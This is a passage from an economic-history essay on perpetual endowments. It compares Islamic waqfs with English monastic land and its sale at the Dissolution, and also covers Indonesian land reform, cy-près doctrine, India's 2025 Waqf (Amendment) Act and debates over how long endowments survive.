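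He attributes the difference to the manager's position as the founder's agent. If thieves kept stealing supplies from several schools in one city, each school's manager could ask the governor for protection. But he could not spend waqf money on an association of schools, because no founder had provided for one, so each manager would face the government alone. The parents could organise, but they would have to find one another and pay the costs themselves. They would also have no practice at organising, since nobody had ever asked them what the school should teach or who should run it.

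Similar limits applied to merging waqfs. Two neighbouring schools might save money by sharing one building and renting out the other, but nobody could ask the dead founders whether they would accept the terms, or which endowment should pay if one roof collapsed. In the nineteenth century, the Egyptian writer Rifaah al-Tahtawi complained that his country had many individual endowments but few associations for joint philanthropy.

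Kuran imagines an alternative history in which a city's waqfs begin to coordinate informally, then set up a council that gradually wins some independence from the state and becomes a town government. European towns had followed a somewhat similar route from the eleventh century, when merchants pooled money for defence and went on to build bridges and regulate markets.

Modern municipalities in the Middle East were all based on European models. Attempts to create them began in the 1820s, and the first started work in Istanbul in 1856 and in Tunis in 1858. Others followed in the 1860s and 1870s. Their founders meant them to tax residents, set their own budgets and make local rules, although they took decades to gain real powers. They cleaned streets, built sewers and supervised markets, and they could take waqf property for new roads if they paid compensation.

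Officials had already been keeping city streets lit and enforcing building standards, and sultans had directed large endowments to places they cared about. Kuran suggests that in the Middle Ages the waqf system handled more complex tasks than European towns did, because the great Middle Eastern cities were so large. But coverage was uneven. When a community asked the Ottoman state for a service, officials almost always told it to find a donor who would found a waqf, so a poor district without wealthy contacts might wait a long time.

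*Did State Absorption of Religious Endowment Catalyze Political Islam?*, from the Middle East Forum, an American think tank, presents waqfs as much more powerful than Kuran does. It argues that waqfs had a kind of sovereignty based on property and legal duty. They controlled land, paid for education and provided welfare, and states that took them over took on those functions. Kuran also reports that Mamluk sultans in Egypt generally backed down when judges and others resisted their attempts to confiscate waqfs.

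The two views are partly compatible. People who depended on waqfs could defend what they already had, but Kuran claims they could not use waqfs to demand anything new, such as a say in taxation. However, his later research with Adıgüzel weakens the idea that waqfs might have grown into town governments. If about two-thirds of Istanbul's deeds mainly supported the founder or the founder's relatives, a council of waqf managers would have consisted largely of people looking after family houses, who had little reason to build sewers together regardless of what the law allowed.

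Kuran also links the waqf to authoritarian rule in the region today. He cites work by Eric Chaney, who found that countries where early Muslim armies conquered more of the territory tend to be less democratic now. But those armies brought other institutions too, including slave soldiers and a close connection between political and religious authority, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the result is due to waqfs.

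### The state, the courts and colonial rule

Sobir Komilov, who works for the Islamic Development Bank, thinks Kuran has misidentified the cause. He argues that waqfs did well while judges were independent and badly once the state controlled the judges. Under the early dynasties, legal scholars mostly lived from trade or from waqf income. Of 3,900 scholars known from the eighth century to the middle of the eleventh, only 9% were state officials. A judge who did not depend on the ruler for a salary could stop him from taking an endowment's property.

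Komilov traces the state's growing role in waqfs to the Seljuk period. Officials began to supervise them in the twelfth century, and after a series of earthquakes in the 1150s the ruler Nur al-Din used waqf income to rebuild. The Ottoman bureaucracy grew from about 2,000 civil servants in 1770 to at least 35,000 in the early twentieth century. Military spending and foreign debt also gave the government reasons to seek more money from land. Komilov argues that under such a government even a flexible Western-style trust would have failed.

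This is a good explanation of why waqfs disappeared, but a weaker one of why the region's economies fell behind, because most of the state's growth came after they already had. Independent courts would have protected waqfs from confiscation, but they would not have solved the problem of static perpetuity, because they would also have enforced terms such as the clause about cabbages.

Komilov's argument exposes a gap in Kuran's. Kuran treats insecure property as the reason people founded waqfs. If rulers had respected private property, owners would have had less need for an endowment they could never sell, and more of them might have kept their land and adapted it. The waqf's rigidity would then be partly a result of bad government. Kuran could answer that waqfs in turn helped bad government to last, but it is hard to say which effect was larger.

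Other scholars blame colonial and post-colonial governments for confiscating waqfs or putting them under central control. That happened in several countries, but it cannot be the full explanation. Komilov accepts that the Middle East was declining before Western powers colonised it, and Ottoman and Egyptian rulers began taking over waqfs when their countries were not colonies, although European governments encouraged them. Kuran also questions whether colonial rule explains the region's authoritarian politics, since former colonies such as India and Brazil have better political records.

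Some explanations of Europe's lead don't involve waqfs. Many economic historians stress competition among Europe's numerous small states, and others stress coal or overseas trade. Most of the world fell behind north-western Europe in the nineteenth century, including China, which was not under waqf law, so something other than waqfs must explain a good part of the gap. Waqfs could still have made the Middle East's position worse.

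### What the region would have had instead

Any estimate of the waqf's economic cost also has to account for what it provided. In the 1640s a Jewish traveller going from Egypt to Istanbul spent most nights at waqf-supported inns that took in people of every faith. Inns like these made trade cheaper. One eighteenth-century endowment in Aleppo owned 67 shops, four inns, three bakeries and several dyeing plants, among other property. These were working businesses in the middle of a commercial city.

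Komilov points out that waqfs spread during the region's most prosperous centuries, when they also paid for schools and research. Prosperity may have led to more waqfs rather than the reverse, but the two were plainly compatible, and Kuran agrees that waqfs served the medieval economy reasonably well.

It is harder to decide what would have replaced waqfs. They look economically harmful compared with secure private property and elected town councils. But if the alternative was property that a sultan could seize whenever a war went badly, some of the inns, shops and fountains would never have existed. Kuran's own theory is that founders built such things because the waqf made their wealth safer, so a fair accounting should credit the waqf with part of the investment whose later misuse he regrets.

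A more direct test would compare land that passed from a perpetual holder to private owners with similar land nearby that did not. The nineteenth-century takeovers of waqfs do not provide a clean test, because governments often kept the income and introduced new courts, commercial laws and stronger property rights in the same decades.

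## What happened when monastic land was sold

The Dissolution of the English monasteries is a better test than the takeovers of waqfs. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII took the property of every monastery in England. The crown then sold most of it, while neighbouring manors stayed with their existing lords. Economists can therefore ask whether parishes where monks had owned land later developed differently from the parishes around them.

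### From survey to sale

Henry VIII became head of the Church in England in 1534 and wanted to know how much revenue he could take from it. The next year his commissioners recorded the income of church property across the country in a survey called the *Valor Ecclesiasticus*. England and Wales then had 825 monasteries.

An act of 1536 dissolved the monasteries with a net income below £200 a year, about half of the total, although some were allowed to continue for a while. A second act followed in 1539. Some abbots signed their property over. Others surrendered it for a pension to avoid a criminal trial, and a few large houses negotiated good terms. By 1540 no monastery was left. The king's men melted the bells into cannon and stripped the lead from the roofs, which made it hard for monks to come back.

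Henry had meant to keep the land and live on its rents, but he needed money for wars with France and Scotland, so he began selling it, usually for twenty times its annual income. *God and Mammon* (Peyton, 2025) reports estimates that the crown had sold between 44% and two-thirds of the land by 1547. The sales raised £812,000 under Henry and another £314,000 under his son Edward VI. Most buyers were gentry, the landowners ranking just below the nobility. Many had been the monks' stewards, rent collectors or tenants.

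### Comparing one parish with the next

*The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015) uses the 1535 survey to find every parish where a monastery owned at least one manor. About 5,200 of the 16,290 parishes and similar districts in its data qualified. It compares these "monastic" parishes with others in the same county, allowing for differences in area and in taxed wealth in 1525.

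They also made a before-and-after comparison, subtracting the change in other parishes from the change in monastic ones. This removes the effect of anything permanent, such as a fast river. The comparison would still mislead if monastic parishes had already been growing faster, so they checked growth in income or taxes between surveys from 1066, 1086, 1332 and 1525. Growth did not differ reliably between the two groups for any of the six pairs of dates.

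| Outcome | Average | Difference in monastic parishes | Before-and-after estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market of 1516 still open in 1600 | 31% | +9 points | +8 points |
| Number of gentry, 1700 | 0.67 | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| Catholics in the population, 1767 | 3% | −1 point | −1 point |
| Men working in agriculture, 1831 | 62% | −3 points | −7 points |
| Men in trade and handicrafts, 1831 | 18% | +2 points | +2 points |
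| At least one textile mill, 1838 | 4% | +1 point | +1 point |
| Common land enclosed by Parliament | 37% | +8 points | No earlier data |
| Wheat yield in bushels per acre, about 1836 | 21.7 | +0.24 | No earlier data |

Monastic parishes had about a third more gentry than the average parish and a third fewer Catholics, and were about a quarter more likely to have a textile mill. The estimated fall in the share of people working in agriculture depends on the method. The smaller estimate is 3 points, or about 5% of the average. The larger is 15%, but it comes from only 877 parishes, because few records survive of what people did for a living in 1381. Wheat yields were about 1% higher.

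Some of the figures for the period before the Dissolution are weak. For religion, Heldring and colleagues assumed that everybody had been Catholic, so the before-and-after estimate adds almost nothing to the simple comparison. For industry, they treated medieval water mills as the forerunners of textile mills, although many medieval mills ground corn.

The effect on mills also looks smaller in absolute numbers. One percentage point of 5,200 parishes is about 50 parishes, out of roughly 650 in England that had a textile mill. Some of those mills might have been built in a neighbouring parish if the monks had never owned land where they stood. Comparing parishes can therefore show where industry settled, but not how much more of it England had as a result.

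### Permanent landlords and permanent tenants

Heldring and colleagues think former monastic land did better because the sales let it pass to people who could farm it more productively, and because it came with fewer permanent tenants.

The permanent tenancies date from after the Black Death of the fourteenth century, when labour was scarce and peasants could bargain for better terms. Many obtained a copyhold, a tenancy at a fixed money rent, named after the tenant's copy of the manor court's record. Some copyholds lasted for a set number of lives, usually three, but copyholds of inheritance passed from heir to heir forever, and their fixed rents became very low in real terms as prices rose. At Amble in 1608, tenants on customary terms paid about £16 a year for land that would have fetched £93 on the open market.

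Monasteries were slower than other landlords to give up serfdom and labour services. Durham Priory was still listing its serfs well into the fifteenth century, and Tavistock Abbey was enforcing labour services in 1497. Heldring and colleagues found the terms of 2,136 tenancies on monastic land, of which 13% were copyholds of inheritance. In England as a whole, such copyholds covered about a third of the land. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a share of tenancies and the second a share of land, and nobody knows how typical the surviving contracts are. Still, monasteries, which held their own land in perpetuity, seem to have been unusually reluctant to grant tenancies that could be inherited.

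When a copyhold for lives ran out, the new owner could raise the rent or choose a better farmer. With a copyhold of inheritance he could do neither, so he had no reason to spend money on the farm.

The tenant might not spend enough either. Suppose a drain costs £10 and would add £12 to the value of what the farm produces. The tenant has a one-in-four chance of leaving for better work in a town and losing the benefit. The drain is worth only £9 to him on average, so he does not dig it. An owner who could sell the farm would dig it, because he would recover the £12 in the price even if he left.

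The historians Henry French and Richard Hoyle object that people could buy, sell and let copyholds much like any other property. If so, a departing tenant could also recover the value of his drain, and the example no longer works. Heldring and colleagues reply that the old tenant would stay on the farm after a sale, with the same incentives as before. This reply covers a landlord selling his interest in the farm, but not a tenant selling his own copyhold.

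The evidence on copyholds is also mixed. In the nineteenth century, monastic parishes had only 0.18 fewer surviving copyholds than other parishes, against an average of 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The before-and-after comparison shows a clear fall in monastic parishes relative to the others, but it covers just 155 parishes in Berkshire and Buckinghamshire. The monastic parishes among them started with slightly more recorded copyholds, 0.54 each against 0.34, though that difference could also be due to chance. The evidence for the later differences between parishes is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of them.

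### How unusual the monks' land was

Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2021) state in the published version of their study that monastic land "could not be sold", but "seldom sold" would be safer. The statute of 1279 did not stop abbeys from selling, and a few of the abbeys Nichols studied gave up land.

Much of the land around the monastic estates was also hard to sell. Peyton reports that family entails, which prevented families from selling, covered between one-third and two-thirds of all land in England. The study therefore compares land that monks rarely sold with a mix of freely traded and entailed land.

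Monks could also change how they used a field, and by the 1530s they had rented most of their land to tenants. The comparison is therefore better evidence about owners who never die than about the fixed terms that Kuran blames in waqfs.

The amount of land sold is uncertain too. Heldring and colleagues describe it as about a third of the country's farmland, but their own figure of a third includes the property of cathedrals and parish churches. Peyton puts the monasteries' share at between a twentieth and a sixth of England. Although 32% of parishes had a monastic manor, a single manor could be a small part of a parish.

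Monks might also have owned land in places that were going to prosper anyway. Heldring and colleagues argue that William the Conqueror scattered estates around the country for political reasons, and they find that the manors monasteries gained after 1066 were no richer than others. They also say that the mortmain statutes effectively ended new gifts, but this overstates the effect, since houses such as Thorney and Cirencester went on acquiring land and could choose what suited them. Still, the results hardly change when they compare parishes within squares five kilometres across, which hold about three parishes each, so any hidden advantage would have to be very local.

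The effects of the land sales are harder to separate from those of the other changes that came with them. England was leaving the Catholic Church in the same years, and the law later punished people who stayed Catholic with fines, the loss of estates and, after 1693, double land tax. A parish with fewer Catholics may have done better because its landowners were safer from these penalties, whether or not a monastery had once owned the land.

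The buyers may have mattered more than the sale itself. The historian R. H. Tawney argued in 1941 that the Dissolution moved land to an unusually business-minded gentry. When Heldring and colleagues accounted for the number of gentry and the share of Catholics in their analysis of textile mills, monastic parishes were still about one percentage point more likely to have a mill, so neither factor seems to explain the whole difference. But they warn that the links between mills and the gentry or Catholics may not be causal. Their data also cannot separate the effect of land becoming easier to sell from the effect of a new owner who wanted more from it, because every sale brought both.

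### Richer families in Devon

Peyton collected the surnames of people who bought monastic land in Devon and matched each with four similar surnames whose bearers had not bought any. He then traced both groups through tax records and land surveys from 1524 to the 1840s.

Both groups started at about the 76th percentile of family wealth. By the 1840s the buyers' surnames had risen above the 82nd percentile and the other group's had fallen below the 72nd. The size of the gap depends partly on how he treats surnames that disappeared from the county. If he leaves them out, one of his two methods shows the buyers' advantage mostly gone by the nineteenth century, but the other still shows it.

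The buyers could get rich without farming well, because anyone who held on to land would have gained as rents rose. After allowing for inflation, rents rose by about half between the sales and 1581, doubled by 1674 and rose by roughly half again by the 1840s. Peyton also accepts that the buyers may have been more capable or better connected than the families he matched them with.

He found much less sign of a change in Devon's economy. In parishes where monastic land's share of local wealth was ten percentage points higher, the share of workers outside both farming and industry was 0.9 points higher. He found no reliable increase in industry, and the presence of buyers' families made no difference. The extra jobs might have been in country houses, which the gentry liked to build near ruined abbeys and fill with servants.

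When Peyton repeated the test on hundreds, districts that each contained several parishes, the result was no longer statistically significant. He concludes that the Dissolution made some families rich without transforming the economy. But his data include only 31 hundreds in Devon. His main estimate for them is a little larger than the one for parishes (0.12 against 0.09), but its margin of error is almost eighteen times as wide, so the test is too weak to show whether the effect disappeared. Devon was also an odd place to look for industrial growth, because its wool trade was collapsing by the early nineteenth century.

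Other historians give different reasons to doubt that the sales raised productivity. Mark Overton dates the main rise in farm productivity to the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, long after the Dissolution. Robert Allen credits small independent farmers, not the gentry. Eric Jones, writing in 2020, doubts that monastic land came with fewer legal burdens, since its buyers spent so much time suing their tenants and neighbours. He adds that many people bought land for status, and some of it became hunting parks.

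### Germany and revolutionary France

Davide Cantoni, Jeremiah Dittmar and Noam Yuchtman studied the German states that became Protestant in the sixteenth century and closed their monasteries. According to Peyton's summary, they found that people's skills and physical capital moved on a large scale from religious uses to more productive secular ones. This fits the English results but has the same weakness, because the states that closed monasteries also changed their religion and took control of the Church.

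In a later case, France's revolutionary government confiscated church land after 1789 and sold it. Theresa Finley, Raphaël Franck and Noel Johnson (2021) found that places where more church land changed hands later had more concentrated landownership, more investment and higher farm productivity. Arnaud Deseau (2023) studied only monastic land and found that places where more of it was redistributed had more machinery, more hired labour and higher productivity.

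But Finley and her colleagues found that other areas gradually caught up during the nineteenth century, as their own land markets developed. In France, Church ownership seems to have delayed investment without holding those places back permanently. In England, Heldring and colleagues find differences even three centuries after the sales. One possible reason is that copyholds of inheritance survived on other English land until 1925, which made it harder for those areas to catch up.

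In all three countries, governments seized the land, and much else changed at the same time. But the studies mostly agree, and the English one compares places close together, so land probably became somewhat more productive after it left the Church. The studies are much weaker evidence that church ownership held back a whole economy.

### What the monasteries had provided

The monasteries had also spent money on other people. The 1535 survey recorded only the alms that a house was bound to give in a benefactor's name, which came to about 2.5% of gross income. Later estimates of total almsgiving range from 5% to 7%. Monks gave away leftovers, lodged travellers and sold pensions in food and drink to people who wanted security in old age. Some ran schools, though historians disagree about how much the schools mattered.

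The monasteries' generosity was limited. They spent about half their income on food and drink, and the monks of Durham each drank about a gallon of ale and a pint of wine a day. But people who depended on a nearby monastery still suffered losses, which do not appear in figures for wheat yields or textile mills.

Tenants had reason to worry too. Monasteries had a reputation for changing rents slowly, and tenants could not know what a new landlord would do. The short tenancies that made monastic land attractive to buyers also made its tenants easier to remove. In October 1536 thousands of people in northern England joined a revolt called the Pilgrimage of Grace. Peyton finds that parishes with more monastic land were more likely to rebel, especially where the land lay away from the monastery and probably had tenants on it. The link is suggestive but not secure, because 13.6% of the random clusters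 of rebel gatherings he generated produced a statistically stronger result.

The crown could have kept the alms going and still sold most of the land. The monasteries' gross income was about £162,000 a year, and even the highest estimate puts their alms at roughly £11,000 of that. Land yielding that much was worth about £227,000 at twenty times its annual income, or a fifth of what the crown raised from the sales under Henry and Edward and spent largely on war.

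## How perpetual holdings resisted reform and how they ended

Henry VIII closed every monastery in England within about four years. Muslim rulers who tried to seize waqfs often had to give up, and sometimes a successor gave the property back. Most of the great endowments still lost their independence eventually, often after a change of regime or religion removed the people and beliefs that protected them.

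### What protected waqfs

A ruler who took sacred property risked his reputation for piety, and founders also threatened anyone who tampered with their endowments. *The Institutional Foundations of Religious Politics* (Bazzi, Koehler-Derrick and Marx, 2019) quotes a deed from about 913 in which Fa'iq ibn Abd Allah, "the Sicilian", warned that anyone who altered his waqf would face a violent death or the fire of Hell.

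Confiscating a waqf drew religious disapproval, and judges could obstruct it in practice. In the two and a half centuries before the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, at least six of its Mamluk rulers tried to confiscate major waqfs to raise money. Kuran reports that they largely failed, mainly because judges resisted. Many legal scholars lived on waqf income, so they were defending their own livelihoods as well as the law. High officials also had an interest in protecting waqfs, because helping the sultan seize a rival's waqf made their own families' waqfs less safe.

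The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II got further than the Mamluks. In the 1470s he expropriated scores of waqfs to pay for his army and an unusually large programme of public works, and he turned hundreds of waqf villages into state property. The seizures caused so much anger that they affected the struggle to succeed him. His son Bayezid II, who needed support, restored the land after taking the throne.

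A ruler could avoid the charge of impiety by arguing that the founder had never owned the property, and so there was no valid waqf to violate. The argument could be true, since officials did sometimes endow land they had taken from the state. After 1517 the Ottomans put Egypt's waqfs under judges loyal to them and required every waqf to prove its legitimacy with documents. This let them claim a substantial amount of property. The six Mamluk failures may make waqfs look safer than they were, because historians can count open confiscations more easily than rulings that a waqf had never existed.

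Kuran finds that seizures were most common after a conquest or a change of dynasty. New rulers could replace the judges, and their followers had not yet put their own fortunes into local waqfs.

### Sheltering land from Indonesia's land reform

Landowners were still using waqfs for protection in the 1960s. Indonesia's president, Sukarno, wanted to give land to poor farmers, and laws passed in 1960 limited how much a household could own. In districts with more than 400 people per square kilometre, a household could keep 5 hectares of irrigated land or 6 of dry land. In districts with 251 to 400, it could keep 7.5 or 9. The government would pay for land above the limit, but mostly in promissory notes.

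Islamic leaders objected that limits on ownership broke Islamic law. The government did not want to antagonise them, so it exempted waqfs with a religious purpose. Family waqfs did not qualify, so an owner could keep land from the state only by giving it away. Under the school of law that most Indonesians followed, an owner could make a waqf simply by telling a cleric in front of one other person. Some owners backdated their gifts. Landowners in the district of Ngawi gave about 240 hectares to an Islamic boarding school at Gontor, which had owned 25.

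The reform then collapsed. By 1965 officials had redistributed 40% of their target in Java, Bali and a neighbouring province, where they had started, and 5% elsewhere. After mass killings of suspected communists in 1965 and 1966, most owners who had lost land to the reform took it back. Owners could not take back land they had made into a waqf, so one who had let the state seize his fields would often have ended up with more land than one who had endowed them.

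Bazzi and colleagues used the line at 400 people per square kilometre to measure what the threat of expropriation did. Farms of 5 to 9 hectares were over the limit in districts above the line but mostly safe in districts below it. If owners used waqfs to escape, districts with many such farms should have gained more waqf land than districts with few, and the gap should have been wider above the line. Four districts close to the line illustrate the method:

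| District | People per sq. km, 1960 | Farms of 5–9 hectares | Share of zoned land in waqfs, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampang | 396 | 72 | 2.0% |
| Malang | 399 | 403 | 3.8% |
| Klungkung | 414 | 21 | 2.3% |
| Bogor | 415 | 297 | 9.2% |

The gap is 1.8 percentage points below the line and 6.9 above it, so these districts suggest that the threat added 5.1 points. The set is imperfect because it includes Klungkung, which is in Bali, where most people are Hindu and would have few waqfs anyway. The full analysis covers 191 districts and about 55,000 villages and allows for differences between island groups.

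In districts above the line, each additional 100 farms of 5 to 9 hectares was associated with about 20% more waqf land per village. The average village also had three more mosques than the usual four, and twice the usual number of Islamic boarding schools. Gifts of land to new mosques had shown no such pattern between 1920 and 1959. The gap appeared in the 1960s and kept growing, perhaps because graduates of the new schools went home and founded others.

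The endowments also had political effects. Between 1999 and 2014, each additional 100 farms in a district was associated with a vote share 4.4 percentage points higher for parties that wanted the state to enforce Islamic law. These parties averaged 15.4% of the vote nationally. Muslims in these districts did not pray or fast noticeably more than Muslims elsewhere. Bazzi and colleagues think the schools spread Islamist ideas, trained future politicians and gave activists a network.

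Indonesia's modern waqfs can cooperate and adapt more easily than traditional ones, and some helped people organise. Their supporters used this ability to organise to seek a larger role for religion in government rather than to build the independent town councils Kuran had imagined.

The study's results on farming are less convincing. Farm income per person was about 44% lower for each additional 100 farms, and output per planted hectare was about 11% lower, although this second result is only weakly significant. Bazzi and colleagues suggest that waqf managers grew food for students when other crops would have paid better, kept old sharecropping arrangements, and spent the income on mosques and schools instead of machinery.

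But waqfs covered only about 0.5% of the land in an average village. By the study's main estimate, a 1% increase in that area would cut the village's farm income per person by 2.5%, which is far too much to come from the waqf land itself. The simple correlation between waqf land and farm income is close to zero. Some other difference between the districts probably explains much of the loss. The study is good evidence that owners used waqfs as a shelter, but much weaker evidence that waqfs made farming less productive.

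### How living people regained control

Registration was the mildest way to bring a perpetual holding under the control of the living. The English licence let the king approve or refuse a transfer of land to an abbey before it happened. The Ottoman demand for documents in Egypt applied to existing waqfs, so a manager could lose property because an ancestor had mislaid a deed.

The Ottoman state took a much larger role in running waqfs in 1826. Just after destroying the Janissaries, the infantry corps that had resisted his reforms, Sultan Mahmud II set up a central administration for endowments that became a ministry. It began with the great imperial waqfs and gradually took in others. The ministry collected their income and paid for their upkeep, and the government could use what was left. The waqfs kept their names and purposes, but officials decided how much each purpose received. Many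 buildings decayed because they received too little of the money.

Kuran argues that governments found it easier to take over waqfs as people saw how poorly the endowments adapted and how often their managers broke the rules. Mahmud's timing suggests a simpler reason as well, since he acted in the year he removed the armed force most able to stop him.

Outright confiscation was easier when the new rulers rejected the founders' religion. A chantry was an English endowment that paid a priest to sing masses for the founder's soul, much as some waqfs paid for prayers. Edward VI's Protestant government denied that masses could help the dead, and in 1547 Parliament abolished the chantries as superstitious. The crown took more than two thousand of them. Some of the money went to grammar schools, several of which are still named after Edward, but the crown sold much of the property.

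Waqf founders in Greece shared the religion of the defeated Ottoman Empire. In 1829, soon after the country broke away from the empire, its new government expropriated waqf land that made up about a third of the country's territory.

Sales made confiscation much harder to reverse. Bayezid could give villages back because they legally belonged to the state. When Mary I returned England to Catholicism, thousands of landowners held church property that they had bought or inherited from buyers. In 1554 the pope's representative agreed that they could keep it.

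Egypt ended family waqfs by giving the property to living people. A 1946 law had already limited new family waqfs to two generations or sixty years. In September 1952, two months after army officers overthrew the king, the new government abolished family waqfs and capped private landholdings at 200 feddans, about 84 hectares. The waqf property went to the founder, if alive, and otherwise to the beneficiaries, who became ordinary owners subject to the cap. This closed the kind of loophole in land reform that Indonesia would open in 1960. In 1953 Egypt also let its endowments ministry spend the income of charitable waqfs on purposes the founders had not chosen.

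English and American courts developed a doctrine called cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible", that lets them change a charity's purpose without taking its property. If the original purpose has become impossible or impractical, the court asks whether the founder wanted to support charity in general or only that one project. If the wish was general, the court chooses a new purpose close to the old one.

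*Jackson v. Phillips*, decided in Massachusetts in 1867, shows how this works. Francis Jackson of Boston left money to turn public opinion against slavery and to help people escaping from it. By the time the court ruled, the United States had abolished slavery. The judges directed the money for changing public opinion to educating freed people in the South, and the money for people escaping slavery to poor Black residents of Boston and the surrounding area.

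A court could have used cy-près to save the widow's mill at the deserted ford, perhaps by sending the bread to travellers at the new bridge. If a few travellers still came to the ford, the traditional doctrine would have been less useful, because the purpose would have been wasteful but not impossible. England's Charities Act of 1960 addressed this problem by allowing courts to change a purpose that had stopped being a suitable and effective use of the money.

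Other reforms gave a waqf's own managers more power. In 1926 Turkey replaced Islamic law with a civil code based on Switzerland's. In 1967 it revived the Turkish word for waqf, *vakıf*, for a new kind of foundation with legal personality. Kuran describes the modern waqf as an organisation that can sue in its own name and has a board with powers like those of a corporation's trustees. It can also work with other waqfs and hold investments that are easy to sell. The founder still sets the purpose, but the board can respond to a change in the market without having to claim that the deed provided for it.

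### India's Waqf (Amendment) Act

People in India still disagree about how much control the state should have over waqfs. State waqf boards oversee the managers, and Parliament changed the rules for both in April 2025 with the Waqf (Amendment) Act, which opponents challenged in the Supreme Court almost immediately.

The government presents the act as a way to fix bad administration. Its press office, the Press Information Bureau, cites poor accounts, incomplete land records and waqf boards' power to declare property a waqf after their own inquiries. It reports 21,618 pending cases, up from 10,381 in 2013. The bureau also says the act stops founders from using family waqfs to deny female heirs their inheritance.

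Another target is "waqf by user", the rule that long religious use can make a property a waqf without a deed. The Leaflet's *Supreme Court refuses to stay Waqf (Amendment) Act in entirety* reports that the court referred to Andhra Pradesh, where the state waqf board had listed thousands of acres of government land as waqf property.

Opponents think the government wants the property. The Supreme Court of India's judgment *In re* (2025) records the argument of their lead lawyer, Kapil Sibal, that a law supposedly meant to protect waqfs would expropriate them. The government's lawyer, Tushar Mehta, replied that existing waqfs by user were safe if they were registered by 8 April 2025, unless the property was in dispute or belonged to the government. Those exceptions cover the properties that opponents were most worried about.

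On 15 September 2025 the court refused to suspend the whole act but blocked parts of it. Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Waqf Amendment Act, 2025* goes through the decision provision by provision. The main disputes stand as follows:

| Provision | Opponents' objection | Interim ruling |
|---|---|---|
| A founder must have practised Islam for five years | No other religion has such a test | Suspended until the government sets a procedure for proving it |
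| Property loses waqf status while an official investigates whether it is government land | The waqf loses before anyone has decided the claim | Suspended; officials cannot decide who owns the land |
| Non-Muslims may sit on waqf bodies | They could hold 12 of 22 seats on the central council and 7 of 11 on a state board | At most 4 of 22 and 3 of 11 |
| No new waqf by user | Many old properties have no deed | In force |
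| An unregistered waqf cannot sue after a six-month grace period | A dispute can block registration, which then blocks the lawsuit | In force |

The judges had little sympathy for managers who had not registered their waqfs. Indian law had required registration for 102 years, since 1923, and the 1995 act let managers register without a deed by giving whatever details they knew. This criticism of the managers is fair, but earlier laws had punished only the manager for failing to register. Now the waqf can lose its right to sue, and the worshippers or poor families who depend on it may never have known that it was unregistered.

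Registration has gone slowly. Shrivastava's *UMEED portal and the crisis of trust* reports that after the December 2025 deadline, 27% of about 872,000 properties were registered on the government's new website. Critics like Shrivastava blame distrust of the state, but missing records could also explain the low figure. In August 2026 Kerala's waqf board asked for four more months because it still had to upload nearly 25,000 of its 60,000 properties, according to Hindustan Times' *SC seeks Centre reply on Kerala Waqf Board plea* (2026).

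The court has not yet decided whether the act is constitutional. On 3 November 2026 it set the hearing for 21 January 2027 and told the parties to finish their written arguments by the end of December (The New Indian Express, *SC to hear pleas challenging Waqf (Amendment) Act's validity*, 2026). It had earlier limited the case to five lead petitions and treated 135 others as side applications. *Waqf Amendment Act 2025* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that the court lifted that limit and let the other applicants file their own petitions.

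Both sides are mainly arguing about who owns the property and who supervises it. None of the provisions in the table would help a manager if the purpose the founder chose has become useless.

### How long a perpetual holding lasts

Suppose a waqf has the same chance *h* of ending each year, whether through theft, decay or confiscation. Its chance of lasting *T* years is then (1 − *h*)^*T*, because it has to survive each year in turn.

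| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 1.6% | 20% | 0.03% | 1 in 10 million |
| 4.5% | 1% | 1 in 10 billion | Practically zero |

Rulers need not be especially greedy for the risk to reach 0.5% a year. Six attempts at confiscation in 250 years is about one every 42 years. If one attempt in five had succeeded, and each success had destroyed every waqf, the yearly risk would have been just under 0.5%.

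The 1.6% row roughly matches the cash waqfs of Bursa, although their real risk was probably lower, since more of them may have survived than are known.

The economist Robin Hanson argued that a donor might do far more good by leaving money to grow for 12,000 years than by giving it away now. In response, the independent essayist Gwern Branwen cited an estimate that 99% of businesses and organisations die within a century. If only 1% survive each century, the chance of lasting 120 centuries is 0.01^120, or 1 in 10^240, which would cancel out almost any amount of compound interest. Branwen added that founders had created many thousands of waqfs and that very few survive. He knew of no surviving endowment from the temples and hospitals of ancient Greece and Rome.

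Philip Trammell, an economist who studies long-term philanthropy, answered that some of the failed institutions might not have been meant to last forever. Branwen's position is stronger here, because most schools of Islamic law did not allow a temporary waqf, and people who paid for yearly masses did not usually name a final year.

Trammell's more important objection was that waqfs did not fail independently. If 1,000 waqfs each face an independent yearly risk of 0.5%, about 82 will be left after 500 years. If they are all in one country and the only danger is a 0.5% yearly risk that the government seizes every waqf at once, there is a 92% chance that none will survive and an 8% chance that all of them will. The average is still 82, but a historian would most likely find no survivors and might conclude that the yearly risk had been enormous. Trammell's own example splits a billion-dollar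 waqf into a billion waqfs of one dollar each. If a single confiscation took them all, we would learn no more than from the loss of the original.

Branwen replied that real waqfs had separate managers, property and purposes, so they were not fragments of one endowment. He accepted that their failures were partly linked, but said this affected only the margin of error around the estimated failure rate. Trammell answered that his argument was about that margin, because thousands of closures could be compatible with a fairly low yearly risk.

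The loss of thousands of Ottoman waqfs under one set of reforms should count as roughly one event. But England, Greece and Egypt confiscated or abolished endowments in different centuries and for different reasons, which makes it harder to blame a single piece of bad luck. Thefts and bad loans in Bursa were also mostly separate events. There are therefore far fewer independent cases than the number of lost waqfs suggests, but enough to make an annual risk of loss as low as 0.1% look optimistic for a typical waqf.

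It is much less useful for predictions over thousands of years. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. The chance of lasting 500 years is then about 30%, the average of 61% and almost zero. Using the average risk of 1.05% would wrongly give 0.5%. Most of the chance of survival comes from the possibility that the risk is very low, so Branwen's 1 in 10^240 depends on being certain that it is not.

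They also disagreed about size. Trammell argued that the case against very long investments requires the risk to rise as a fund grows. Branwen thought it plainly did, because large fortunes attract attempts to seize them, and he gave the English Church and Japan's powerful Buddhist monasteries as examples. The Dissolution supports him only in part. The Church's total wealth made it worth robbing, but Henry VIII closed the smaller monasteries first, so even a small endowment can be in danger if it belongs to a rich group.

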